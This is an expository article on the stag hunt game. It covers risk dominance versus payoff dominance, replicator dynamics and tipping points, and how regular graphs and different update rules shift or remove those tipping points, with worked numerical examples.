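# The stag hunt on lattices and graphs: tipping points, basins of attraction and the limits of risk dominance

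## The stag hunt and how it behaves when everyone meets everyone

The stag hunt is a two-player game in which each player chooses between cooperating and a safe solitary option. Cooperating gives the higher payoff, but only if both players do it. Economists use the game to study bank runs and technologies that are useless until enough people adopt them. It has two stable outcomes, a good one and a mediocre one, and most of the theory concerns which one a population reaches.

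In a large population where every member is equally likely to meet every other (a "well-mixed" population), cooperation takes over if the initial share of cooperators is above a threshold and dies out if it is below. Real hunters, firms and neighbours mostly deal with a few particular others, which mathematicians represent by placing the players on a lattice or some other network. On a network, the threshold can move or vanish. The well-mixed case is still the place to begin, because results about networks are compared with it.

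### Rousseau's hunters

The game takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's discourse on inequality of 1755. A group of early humans stalks a stag together, as the John Templeton Foundation retells it, until one of them sees a chance to catch a hare and leaves, caring little that the others will now go hungry. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), pointed out how much the story leaves open, including what a hare is worth next to a share of the deer. The formal game fills the gaps with four numbers. Two hunters choose at the same moment, and neither can bind the other to a promise. Each hunter's payoff is then:

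| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | R | S |
| **Hunt hare** | T | P |

The game is a stag hunt when R > T ≥ P > S. Because R exceeds T, a hunter whose partner hunts stag does better by hunting stag too. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, T exceeds R, so a player gains by deserting a partner who cooperates. Because P exceeds S, a lone stag hunter is worse off than a hare hunter. T may exceed P because a hare may be worth a little more when the partner is hunting stag and nobody competes for the hares. Skyrms counts games where T exceeds P as stag hunts, since the tension between risk and mutual benefit is the same.

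Most of what follows needs only a simpler version of the game, with R = 1, S = 0 and T = P = h, where h lies between 0 and 1. A stag hunter gets 1 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter gets h whatever the partner does. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) gives an example in which two hunters share a stag worth 10 and a hare is worth 3. Each stag hunter then gets 5, and dividing all the payoffs by 5 gives h = 0.6, which will serve as the worked example.

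Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players expect to meet again. He takes a dilemma that gives payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited, and supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. One strategy, Trigger, cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. The other defects from the start. The expected payoffs over the whole run are R = 7.5, S = 4, T = 7 and P = 5, which make the game a stag hunt. On Skyrms's reading, repetition changes the problem of cooperation from one of temptation to one of trust.

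### Two equilibria, and two ways to rank them

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is strict if each player would lose by doing so. The stag hunt has two strict equilibria: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. With h = 0.6, a player who switches to hare while their partner hunts stag drops from 1 to 0.6, and one who switches to stag while their partner hunts hare drops from 0.6 to 0.

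Since both outcomes are equilibria, game theorists need another criterion to choose between them, and there are two main candidates. The first is Pareto efficiency, or payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that gives both players a higher payoff. In the simple version of the game, that is always stag.

The second criterion is risk dominance. If a hunter has no idea what the partner will do and treats the two choices as equally likely, stag yields (R + S)/2 on average and hare yields (T + P)/2. Stag is therefore risk-dominant if R + S > T + P, and hare is if the inequality is reversed. With h = 0.6, stag yields 0.5 and hare yields 0.6, so hare is risk-dominant. The condition for stag is equivalent to R − T > P − S, which means that a player loses more by unilaterally leaving the stag equilibrium than by unilaterally leaving the hare equilibrium.

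John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed both criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the four axioms from which they derived risk dominance for two-by-two games. One of them, best-reply invariance, requires that two games with the same best replies have the same equilibrium selected. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs a hunter can get from a hare-hunting partner in the h = 0.6 game gives S = 0.5 and P = 1.1. The bonus comes with either choice, so no best reply changes and hare remains risk-dominant. But two hare hunters now earn 1.1 each, against 1 for two stag hunters, so hare is now the efficient equilibrium. Payoff dominance therefore violates the axiom, and risk dominance does not depend on which equilibrium is better for everyone.

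When the two criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave precedence to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme finds their arguments less than compelling, and notes that they admitted as much in a postscript. They were troubled by Robert Aumann's argument that talking beforehand is not enough to make two rational hunters agree on the stag and keep to it. If T > P, a hunter who secretly intends to hunt hare also does better when his partner hunts stag. He will therefore propose the stag whatever he means to do, and his proposal carries no information. (When T = P, as in the simple version, he is indifferent to his partner's choice and the argument is much weaker.) Harsanyi and Selten concluded that payoff dominance has to be part of one's idea of rationality from the start.

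Harsanyi later changed his mind and put risk dominance first. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) replaces his earlier theory with one that measures how strong each player's incentive is to use each strategy, estimates from those incentives how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one.

Two years earlier, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) had made a quite different argument for risk dominance in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, supposing that players observe the payoffs with a little noise. In an example from Van Damme's survey, two stag hunters get 4 each and a lone one gets 0. A hare hunter gets x, or x + 1 if the partner hunts stag, and each player observes x with a slight error. Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does if x is below 0, and hare is if x is above 3. Between these values,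 the game is an ordinary stag hunt.

If a player's reading falls exactly at the edge of the region where stag is already the settled choice, the partner's reading is as likely to lie below the edge as above it, so the partner hunts stag with a probability of at least one half. At those odds stag is worth at least 2 and hare about x + 0.5, so stag remains the better choice as long as x is below 1.5, and the region must extend at least that far. The same reasoning extends the hare region down from the other side until the two meet at 1.5, where R + S = T + P. The even odds about the partner, which risk dominance seemed to assume arbitrarily, therefore follow from the reasoning of a player at the edge.

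### The tipping point

Most work on populations drops the assumption, used so far, that players reason about the game. In the 1994 seminar on John Nash's work (Nobel Prize, 2017), the economist Jörgen Weibull pointed to a passage in Nash's unpublished dissertation on what Nash called the "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium. In this interpretation, large populations play the game repeatedly in random matchings. The players need not be rational or know the game's structure, as long as they learn from experience which strategies do well. An equilibrium is then a stable pattern of average behaviour.

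The standard model of this kind is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of stag hunters in a very large population. Under random matching a hunter meets a stag hunter with probability x, so the average payoffs are

U(stag) = Rx + S(1 − x)

U(hare) = Tx + P(1 − x).

Miękisz derives the equation from a simple bookkeeping of who reproduces. In a short interval ε, a fraction ε of the population plays, and each of those players leaves behind a number of successors equal to its payoff. If n is the number of stag hunters, the new number is (1 − ε)n + εn·U(stag). The total population grows in the same way, with the population's average payoff Ū = x·U(stag) + (1 − x)·U(hare) in place of U(stag). Dividing the one by the other gives the new share of stag hunters, and letting ε shrink to zero gives

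dx/dt = x[U(stag) − Ū] = x(1 − x)[U(stag) − U(hare)].

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. The payoff difference in the last bracket is a straight line in x, and it crosses zero at

x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P).

In terms of this number the equation reads

dx/dt = (R − S − T + P) · x(1 − x)(x − x*).

The first factor is positive in any stag hunt, so the direction of change depends on the sign of x − x*. The share of stag hunters rises to 1 if it starts above x* and falls to 0 if it starts below. The population is therefore bistable, meaning that both uniform states are stable and the starting mix determines which one it reaches. At x* the two strategies earn the same, so the population could in principle stay there, but even the smallest disturbance grows, which is why x* is called the tipping point.

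For the simple version, the first factor equals 1, P − S equals h, and the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − h). The tipping point is therefore x = h, the value of a hare. With h = 0.6, stag hunting spreads only if more than 60% of the population hunts stag at the start. A 55% majority of stag hunters dies out, because each initially earns 0.55 on average while each hare hunter earns 0.6.

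The other examples lie on the same side of one half:

| Game | R | S | T | P | x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stag (Miękisz) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Deer worth 4, hare worth 3 (Skyrms) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Aumann's game, slightly modified (van Damme) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (Skyrms) | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.67 |

Hare is risk-dominant in all four, though the definition doesn't require this. With h = 0.3, stag would be both efficient and risk-dominant, but that case is less useful for comparing the two criteria because they agree.

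According to Skyrms, a population of hare hunters cannot reach the better state under the replicator equation. Near the all-hare state, hunting hare earns more, so any few stag hunters who appear die out. To move from hare to stag, the population would first have to accept a lower average payoff, and the equation has no mechanism to carry it through that decline. In the simple version, the average payoff is h + x(x − h), which is below h for every mix between 0 and the tipping point. With h = 0.6, the average falls to 0.51 when 30% hunt stag.

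Like risk dominance, the equation for a well-mixed population does not depend on which equilibrium is efficient. It contains only the difference between U(stag) and U(hare), so the bonus of 0.5 for meeting a hare hunter made hare the efficient equilibrium without changing any trajectory or moving x* from 0.6.

### Three readings of risk dominance

The term "risk dominance" is often used for three related ideas, all of which can be expressed through the tipping point x*. In the original sense, a strategy is risk dominant if it is the better reply for a single player who thinks their partner is equally likely to play either strategy. Facing such a partner is equivalent to facing a population with x = 1/2, so hare is the better reply exactly when x* is above 1/2.

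The threshold x* also separates two basins of attraction, where the basin of an outcome is the set of starting states that lead to it. The all-hare basin runs from 0 to x*, and the all-stag basin runs from x* to 1. Hare has the larger basin, again, exactly when x* exceeds one half. If h = 0.6 and every starting share is equally likely, 60% of starts lead to all-hare. Experimenters also use this measure. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, define the size of stag's basin as the highest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which stag is still worth choosing, which is 1 − x*. They find that this size predicts what people do in the laboratory better than knowing only which strategy is risk-dominant.

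Suppose 100 hunters normally choose the better reply but occasionally make mistakes. If they all hunt hare and h = 0.6, about 60 must switch to stag by mistake at roughly the same time before stag becomes the better choice for the rest. Only about 40 mistakes are needed to move the population from all stag to all hare. If mistakes are rare and independent, 60 at once are far less likely than 40, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob and, separately, Young proved this in 1993.

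All three readings compare x* with one half, so they always agree in a well-mixed population. This agreement depends on describing the population with a single number, x. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, show how the basin sizes change under a slightly more detailed description. They let two players adjust their mixed strategies separately, each by its own replicator equation, so a starting state is a point in a square instead of on a line. In the stag hunt they study, the risk-dominant equilibrium still has the larger basin, about 73.6% of the square, but that figure is not a value of x*, and the boundary between the basins is now a curve instead of a point.

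With 100 players on a network, there are 2 to the power of 100 possible arrangements of stag and hare, and 60 stag hunters might form one solid block or be scattered among the rest. The overall share of stag hunters therefore no longer determines the mix of strategies a particular player faces. The number of accidents needed to upset a state can also depend on where they happen. Which of the three readings still predicts the outcome, and when, is thus an open question for each kind of network and each way of revising strategies.

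### Neighbours and rules for changing strategy

A graph consists of points and links between them. In a game on a graph, each point is a player, and linked players are neighbours who play each other. A player's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours, and a graph is regular if all players have the same degree. The well-mixed population is the extreme case in which everyone is linked to everyone.

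A lattice is a regular graph with a repeating geometric pattern. Common examples are the ring, where each player has one neighbour on either side, and the square grid, where each has four neighbours or, counting diagonals, eight. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no player sits at a border. A random regular graph also gives every player exactly k neighbours but draws the links at random. The practical difference is that many lattices have many short loops, because a player's neighbours are each other's neighbours or share other neighbours nearby, whereas a large random regular graph has few.

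The other ingredient is the update rule, by which players change strategy. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review written for physicists, remark that in large populations the random detail of individual decisions usually averages out into smooth aggregate behaviour. On a network the detail of the rule matters far more. Some rules come from biology and speak of fitness, which means a baseline reproductive rate plus some multiple of the game payoff. These are the main ones:

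- Birth-death: one player reproduces, with fitter players likelier to be the one, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Death-birth: a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with chances in proportion to their fitness.
- Proportional imitation: a random player keeps its own strategy or takes over a neighbour's, with chances in proportion to the fitness of each. (Some authors use the name for a rule in which the player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the gap.)
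- Pairwise comparison: a player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises smoothly with the neighbour's payoff advantage, so that it sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less.
- Best response: a player switches to whichever strategy would pay more against its neighbours' current choices.
- Logit response: a player makes the same calculation but chooses at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the payoff difference, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.
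- Unconditional imitation: a player copies whichever neighbour earned most in the last round, unless it earned at least as much itself.

Best response and logit response differ from the other update rules because a player who calculates can take up a strategy that nobody is using. Copying and inheritance from a parent only pass on strategies already in use. Weibull had already made this distinction for large populations in his seminar contribution, where he separated "innovative" from "imitative" adaptation.

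On a network, a player choosing a best response compares two strategies against the same neighbours, whereas a player who copies compares payoffs that different players earned against different neighbours. For example, on a square grid where each player has four neighbours and h = 0.6, a hare hunter may have a single stag-hunting neighbour whose other three neighbours all hunt stag. That neighbour averages 0.75 per game, more than the 0.6 of any hare hunter, so under unconditional imitation the hare hunter switches to stag. His best response, however, is to stay with hare, because with only one stag hunter beside him he would average 0.25 from hunting stag.

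## How a regular graph shifts or removes the tipping point

When everyone meets everyone, the tipping point of the simple stag hunt is h, the value of a hare. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) derives the ordinary replicator equation with altered payoffs for a regular graph, where every player has k neighbours. The change in payoffs depends on k and on the update rule, and it usually moves the tipping point. If players have few neighbours, the tipping point can move below 0 or above 1. One of the two uniform states is then unstable, and every mixed population ends up in the other.

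### Neighbours become alike

The well-mixed equation depends only on x, the share of stag hunters, because every player faces the same mix. On a graph, offspring land next to their parents and imitators sit next to the players they copied, so players with the same strategy form clusters. On average, the share of stag hunters among a stag hunter's neighbours is therefore higher than x, and among a hare hunter's neighbours it is lower. Let q(s|s) be the probability that a stag hunter's neighbour also hunts stag, and q(s|h) the probability that a hare hunter's neighbour hunts stag.

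These probabilities are hard to calculate exactly. How a pair of neighbours changes depends on the players around the pair, so the equation for pairs involves groups of three, the equation for groups of three involves groups of four, and so on. Ohtsuki and Nowak stop at pairs, using a method called pair approximation. They assume that if you know the strategy of a player's neighbour, learning the strategy of another of that neighbour's neighbours gives you no more information about the player. This is exactly true on an infinite tree, because the only path between the two players runs through the neighbour they share. On other graphs it is an approximation.

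The other simplification is weak selection. Each player adds up the payoffs from its k games, and its fitness is 1 − w + w × (total payoff), where w is small. If w were zero, strategies would spread by chance alone, a process called the voter model. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) describes weak selection as a marginal game effect added to this model. Chance rearranges neighbourhoods at a rate that does not depend on w, whereas the game changes the overall share x at a rate proportional to w, which is far slower. Ohtsuki and Nowak can therefore treat x as fixed while the neighbourhoods settle, and then work out whether the game raises or lowers x.

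To find where the neighbourhoods settle, consider what happens when a copy of a stag hunter replaces one of its neighbours. The link between the original and the copy now certainly joins two stag hunters. The copy's other k − 1 neighbours are two links away from the original. In balance, this gives

k · q(s|s) = 1 + (k − 1)[q(s|s) · q(s|s) + q(s|h) · q(h|s)],

where q(h|s) = 1 − q(s|s). The square bracket is the probability that a player two links away from a stag hunter also hunts stag, and pair approximation is what allows it to be written in terms of pairs. The solution is

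q(s|s) = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1)

q(s|h) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1).

When each player has k neighbours and a fraction x of all players hunt stag, the share of stag hunters is 1/(k − 1) higher among a stag hunter's neighbours than among a hare hunter's, whatever the value of x. With three neighbours each and 10% stag hunters overall, 55% of a stag hunter's neighbours hunt stag, against 5% of a hare hunter's. If stag hunters become extremely rare on this graph, about half of a stag hunter's neighbours still hunt stag. The same formulas hold under birth-death, death-birth and proportional imitation updating.

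### What happens where the two strategies meet

The number of stag hunters can change only where a stag hunter and a hare hunter are neighbours. Under birth-death updating, the number rises by one when the stag hunter's offspring replaces the hare hunter, and falls by one when the hare hunter's offspring replaces the stag hunter. Whether stag hunting tends to spread therefore depends on how the average payoff of the stag hunters at these links compares with that of the hare hunters.

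In the simple version of the game (R = 1, S = 0, T = P = h), the stag hunter gets nothing from the hare hunter at the other end of the link. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours gives it 1 with probability q(s|s), so its total is (k − 2)x + 1 on average. The hare hunter gets h from every neighbour, or kh in all. Stag spreads if

(k − 2)x + 1 > kh,

and the tipping point is therefore

x* = (kh − 1)/(k − 2).

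With k = 3 this is 3h − 1. In pairwise comparison, the two players joined by a link also compete directly. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that this rule leads to the same equation as birth-death when selection is weak.

Death-birth and proportional imitation need longer calculations, because players compete there to fill the same place and need not be each other's neighbours. The result has the same form under all three rules. Apart from a constant factor that affects only the speed,

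dx/dt = x(1 − x)[U(stag) − U(hare) + m],

where U(stag) and U(hare) are the average payoffs from the well-mixed equation and m measures local competition:

| Update rule | Local-competition term m |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Proportional imitation | [(k + 3)R + 3S − 3T − (k + 3)P]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

The graph is equivalent to a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game. In that game, a stag hunter gets S + m against a hare hunter, and a hare hunter gets T − m against a stag hunter. The payoffs between like players, R and P, don't change.

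The term m has two ingredients. R − P compares what stag hunters earn from each other with what hare hunters earn from each other, which matters more when like players cluster. Ohtsuki and Nowak call this part assortativeness. S − T compares what the two earn when they meet, which matters because a player can do well by leaving its local competitors with little, and they call this part spite. In a stag hunt with an efficient all-stag outcome, assortativeness favours stag and spite favours hare. With k = 3, the simple version gives

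- birth-death: m = (1 − h) − h
- death-birth: m = (1 − h) − h/4
- proportional imitation: m = (1 − h) − h/2.

The gain from clustering, 1 − h, is the same under each update rule. The rules differ in how much weight they give to h, the amount by which a stag hunter's payoff falls short of a hare hunter's when the two meet.

### The tipping point with three neighbours

Since U(stag) − U(hare) = x − h in the simple version, the tipping point on a graph is x* = h − m. For k = 3 and the three values h = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, this gives:

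| | Formula for x* | h = 0.4 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | h | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Birth-death | 3h − 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | none (1.1) |
| Death-birth | (9h − 4)/4 | none (−0.1) | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| Proportional imitation | (5h − 2)/2 | 0 (borderline) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When h = 0.6, hare is risk-dominant and stag is efficient. If 55% of the players hunt stag at the start, stag dies out in a well-mixed population. It also dies out under birth-death, where 80% would be needed, but it takes over under death-birth and proportional imitation.

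Birth-death multiplies the tipping point's distance from one half by k/(k − 2), which is 3 for k = 3, so it enlarges whichever basin of attraction was already larger in the well-mixed population. This hurts stag if hare had the larger basin, and changes nothing if h is one half. The other rules do not consistently favour stag either. At h = 0.7, proportional imitation raises the tipping point from 0.7 to 0.75, because the loss to hare-hunting neighbours now outweighs the gain from clustering. Death-birth helps stag when h is below 0.8 and hurts it above that.

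The outcome depends on the starting mix (bistability) only when x* lies strictly between 0 and 1. For k = 3, this requires h between 1/3 and 2/3 under birth-death, between 4/9 and 8/9 under death-birth, and between 2/5 and 4/5 under proportional imitation.

### When only one uniform state is stable

At h = 0.7 under birth-death, the formula puts the tipping point at 1.1. No population can consist of 110% stag hunters. What the number means is that

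dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 1.1)

is negative for every mix, so stag hunters decline even if they start at 99%.

This is true even though all-stag is still a strict Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium condition compares a player's payoff with what he would have earned by playing differently, whereas his success in reproducing depends on how his payoff compares with his neighbours'. In an all-stag population where everyone has three neighbours, a player who switches alone to hare earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 instead of 3, so he loses by switching, as in the two-player game. But he also lowers each neighbour's payoff from 3 to 2. Under birth-death he competes with those neighbours for places, and he has the advantage because his 2.1 exceeds their 2.

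All-stag is now a one-sided unstable equilibrium. If every player hunts stag, the population stays there because there are no hare hunters to copy. Once a few hare hunters appear, the population moves away from all-stag and does not return. The instability is one-sided because the share of stag hunters cannot rise above 1. All-hare is then the only attractor, meaning the only state that the population approaches from nearby starts, and the population approaches it from every mixed start.

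With m = −0.4, the equivalent well-mixed game has R = 1, S = −0.4, T = 1.1 and P = 0.7. Hare is now the better choice against either partner, but two stag hunters still do better than two hare hunters, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The change can also go in the opposite direction. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that death-birth updating on a graph with k = 3 makes a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 bistable, with a tipping point at 5/7.

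At h = 0.4 under death-birth updating, stag always wins. Since m = 0.5, S rises to 0.5 and T falls to −0.1, which makes stag the better choice against either partner. The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x + 0.1), which is positive for every mix of the two strategies. All-hare is still a strict Nash equilibrium of the two-player game, but on the graph it is unstable, and all-stag is the only attractor.

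Under weak selection, a lone stag hunter can leave a small cluster of stag hunters, even though it earns nothing while the hare hunters around it earn 1.2 each. The payoff difference has only a small effect on who fills the next empty place, so luck mostly decides the fate of the first few stag hunters, and many disappear. By the time payoffs have had much effect, about half of the remaining stag hunters' neighbours also hunt stag on average, as described by q(s|s). The equation concerns that average and does not guarantee that any particular stag hunter will start a takeover.

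### Exactly at the edge

Proportional imitation at h = 0.4 falls exactly on the border, with x* = 0. The equation is then

dx/dt = x²(1 − x),

and stag hunters increase from any positive share. All-hare is therefore unstable, but only just. Near zero the growth of stag is proportional to x² instead of x, so the rarer stag hunters are, the more slowly they multiply. In the equation's own units of time, it takes about 50 units for them to double from 1% and about 500 to double from 0.1%. If h were 0.35 instead, x* would be −0.125 and doubling would take roughly five or six units however rare they were.

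At the opposite border, such as h = 2/3 under birth-death, x* equals 1 and hare hunters slowly displace stag hunters in the same way. The uniform state at the border always loses in a stag hunt. A rare newcomer does exactly as well as the players around it, and it does better once there are more of its kind, because coordinating with one's own kind raises a player's payoff. In a finite population, though, randomness in who copies whom can easily outweigh such a weak advantage. An exact tie requires a precise coincidence of payoffs, so it matters mostly as a sign that change will also be very slow at nearby values of h.

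### Graphs with more neighbours

The same calculation for any k above 2 gives the full range of hare values for which the starting mix matters:

| | Lower limit for h | Upper limit for h | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1/k | 1 − 1/k | 0.33–0.67 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.17–0.83 | 0.10–0.90 |
| Death-birth | (k + 1)/k² | 1 − 1/k² | 0.44–0.89 | 0.31–0.94 | 0.19–0.97 | 0.11–0.99 |
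| Proportional imitation | (k + 3)/[k(k + 2)] | 1 − 3/[k(k + 2)] | 0.40–0.80 | 0.29–0.88 | 0.19–0.94 | 0.11–0.98 |

Stag wins from any mixed start when h is below the lower limit, and hare does when h is above the upper limit. As k grows, the lower limits go to 0 and the upper limits go to 1, so the window between them widens to cover every h from 0 to 1. The tipping point also approaches h. For h = 0.6, the tipping point under birth-death updating is 0.8 with three neighbours, 0.7 with four, 0.65 with six and 0.625 with ten. Under death-birth updating, it is 0.35, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.56 for the same numbers of neighbours.

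This is expected from the formula for m, which has k − 2 in the denominator. A player with a hundred neighbours faces close to the overall mix, and one more neighbour of its own kind hardly matters. The tipping point disappears mostly on sparse graphs. With ten neighbours per player, it disappears only if a hare is worth almost nothing or almost as much as a share of the stag.

### Risk dominance, efficiency and the size of the basins

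In a well-mixed population, the risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin of attraction. This remains true on a regular graph under birth-death, because the tipping point crosses one half only when h does. It can fail under death-birth, where stag has the larger basin whenever h is below (k + 1)/(2k), which is 2/3 for k = 3. At h = 0.6 and k = 3, stag's basin covers 65% of starting shares, although hare is risk-dominant. At the same h, the two basins are equal with five neighbours, and hare's is larger with six or more. For proportional imitation, the corresponding limit on h is (k + 3)/[2(k + 2)], which is 0.6 for k = 3.

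Ohtsuki and Nowak use an example with R between 1 and 3, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2. It falls outside the definition of the stag hunt used here because T is less than P, but it has the same two strict equilibria. The second strategy is risk-dominant throughout, and the first is efficient once R exceeds 2, so risk dominance and efficiency conflict for R between 2 and 3. In a well-mixed population the tipping point is 2/(1 + R), which is above one half for all R below 3.

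On a graph, birth-death makes the basin of the risk-dominant strategy larger still. The efficient strategy gets the larger basin

- under death-birth if R > (3k + 1)/(k + 1)
- under proportional imitation if R > (3k + 7)/(k + 3).

For k = 3 these thresholds are 2.5 and about 2.67. Both rise towards 3 as k grows, which narrows the range of R where the efficient strategy has the larger basin without being risk dominant. At R = 2.8 and k = 3, the tipping point is 0.53 in a well-mixed population, 0.58 under birth-death, 0.38 under death-birth and 0.45 under proportional imitation.

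Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that death-birth and imitation can favour Pareto efficiency over risk dominance, but they do not always do so. With R = 2.3, the first strategy is efficient but has the smaller basin under all three rules. Death-birth and imitation favour the efficient strategy only when its advantage is large and each player has few neighbours.

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018), which extends the equation to graphs with communities, restates the same two thresholds but describes the first strategy as both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant once R exceeds them. In that paper, "risk-dominant" refers to the strategy with the larger basin on the graph. In the original sense, the risk-dominant strategy is the better reply at even odds. That is still the second strategy, and the graph does not change it. Both descriptions imply the same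 population behaviour.

Efficiency can affect the tipping point on a graph because R − P, the difference between the two equilibrium payoffs, appears in m with extra weight. The well-mixed equation has no such term, which is why the bonus of 0.5 for meeting a hare hunter did not move the well-mixed tipping point in the h = 0.6 game, even though it made all-hare efficient. With k = 3, the bonus also has no effect under birth-death, where the tipping point stays at 0.8, but it moves the tipping point from 0.35 to 0.725 under death-birth and from 0.5 to 0.75 under proportional imitation. Two games with identical best replies can therefore behave very differently on the same graph, although best-reply invariance, one of the axioms from which Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance, requires selecting the same equilibrium in both. The general condition for stag to have the larger basin reduces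 to an inequality with one additional number, the structure coefficient.

### Evolutionary stability on graphs

A narrower question than the size of the basins is whether a uniform population can resist a few newcomers. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can keep out a small fraction of players using another. In a well-mixed population every strict Nash equilibrium has this property. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, derived the conditions for regular graphs. An all-stag population resists hare hunters if

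- birth-death: (k − 1)R + S > (k − 1)T + P
- death-birth: (k² − 1)R + S > (k² − k − 1)T + (k + 1)P
- proportional imitation: (k² + 2k − 3)R + 3S > (k² + k − 3)T + (k + 3)P.

Exchanging R with P and S with T gives the condition for an all-hare population to resist stag hunters. With R = 1, S = 0 and T = P = h, the inequalities give exactly the limits of the bistability windows above. When k is very large, the condition for all-stag becomes R > T, the ordinary condition for a strict Nash equilibrium.

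When each player has few neighbours, the payoffs that involve newcomers also matter, even though newcomers are rare. Once the neighbourhoods have settled, if we set aside one of a newcomer's neighbours, on average one of the remaining k − 1 is also a newcomer. Ohtsuki and Nowak therefore picture the invasion as a single line of newcomers whose tip advances into the resident population or retreats. The residents are safe if the tip is more likely to retreat than to advance.

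Under birth-death updating, whether a line of hare hunters grows at its tip depends only on the payoffs of the two players on either side of the boundary there. In an otherwise all-stag population with k = 3, the stag hunter next to the tip earns 2 and the hare hunter at the tip earns 3h. The line therefore grows if h exceeds 2/3, the upper limit of the window.

Death-birth takes a little more counting. Take a line of stag hunters among hare hunters, again with k = 3, and let h = 0.4. There are two ways for the boundary to move:

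- The hare hunter just beyond the tip dies. The stag hunter at the tip, who earns 1, competes for the place with two hare hunters, who earn 1.2 each.
- The stag hunter at the tip dies. The stag hunter behind it earns 2, and the hare hunter across the boundary in question earns 1.2.

Ohtsuki and Nowak multiply each payoff by the number of opponents of the other type in that contest, then add the results. In the first contest, stag scores 2 × 1 = 2 and hare scores 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. In the second, stag scores 2 and hare scores 1.2. Stag totals 4 and hare 3.6, so the line of stag hunters tends to grow. In general, hare totals 9h, which exceeds stag's 4 only if h is above 4/9.

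The newcomer at the tip does worse in the first contest than the hare hunters it meets. The invasion succeeds because of the stag hunter one place back, who has a stag-hunting partner on either side. The usual test of an equilibrium includes no such player, because it considers a single player deviating while everyone else stays put.

A strategy can also be evolutionarily stable on a graph without being a Nash equilibrium. In an example from the 2008 paper, residents earn 1 from each other and 3 from a newcomer, while newcomers earn 2 from a resident and nothing from each other. The residents' strategy is not an equilibrium, because a player in a resident population would gain by switching. But newcomers on a graph end up beside other newcomers. With k = 3, a newcomer at the edge of a cluster, beside one newcomer and two residents, earns 4. The resident facing it, also beside one newcomer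 and two residents, earns 5, and the residents resist invasion under all three rules.

### How far the equation can be trusted

To test the conditions, Ohtsuki and Nowak simulated populations of 10,000 players with w = 0.01. They switched 100 randomly chosen players to the other strategy, ran the population for five generations, and checked whether the number of newcomers had risen or fallen on average over 10,000 runs. One set of games was pure coordination, in which residents earn 1 from each other, newcomers earn d from each other, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. Because S = T in these games, spite plays no part and the prediction is the same for all three rules: the newcomers spread if d exceeds k − 1. On random regular graphs with three to six neighbours, the simulations agreed well with the predictions for all the games and rules tested.

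Pair approximation was less reliable on lattices. It fit very well on a lattice with three neighbours per player and fairly well on the square grid with four, but poorly on a lattice with six. The fit worsened as the shortest loops shrank from six links to four to three, because pair approximation ignores any second route by which two players influence each other, and the error is larger when that route is shorter. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* likewise reports that under death-birth updating, pair approximation matches the results of the other main approach only on graphs without triangles. The numbers above are therefore least dependable for groups in which everyone's neighbours know each other.

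In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett (2014) proved without pair approximation that a replicator equation with altered payoffs still describes the game's effect on infinite lattices with three or more dimensions. Under birth-death, m is still a constant times R + S − T − P. He calculates the constant from the probabilities that random walks starting at neighbouring points will meet. For the cubic lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the constant is between 0.47 and 0.50 by his figures. Pair approximation gives 1/(k − 2) = 0.25, which is too low by about half.

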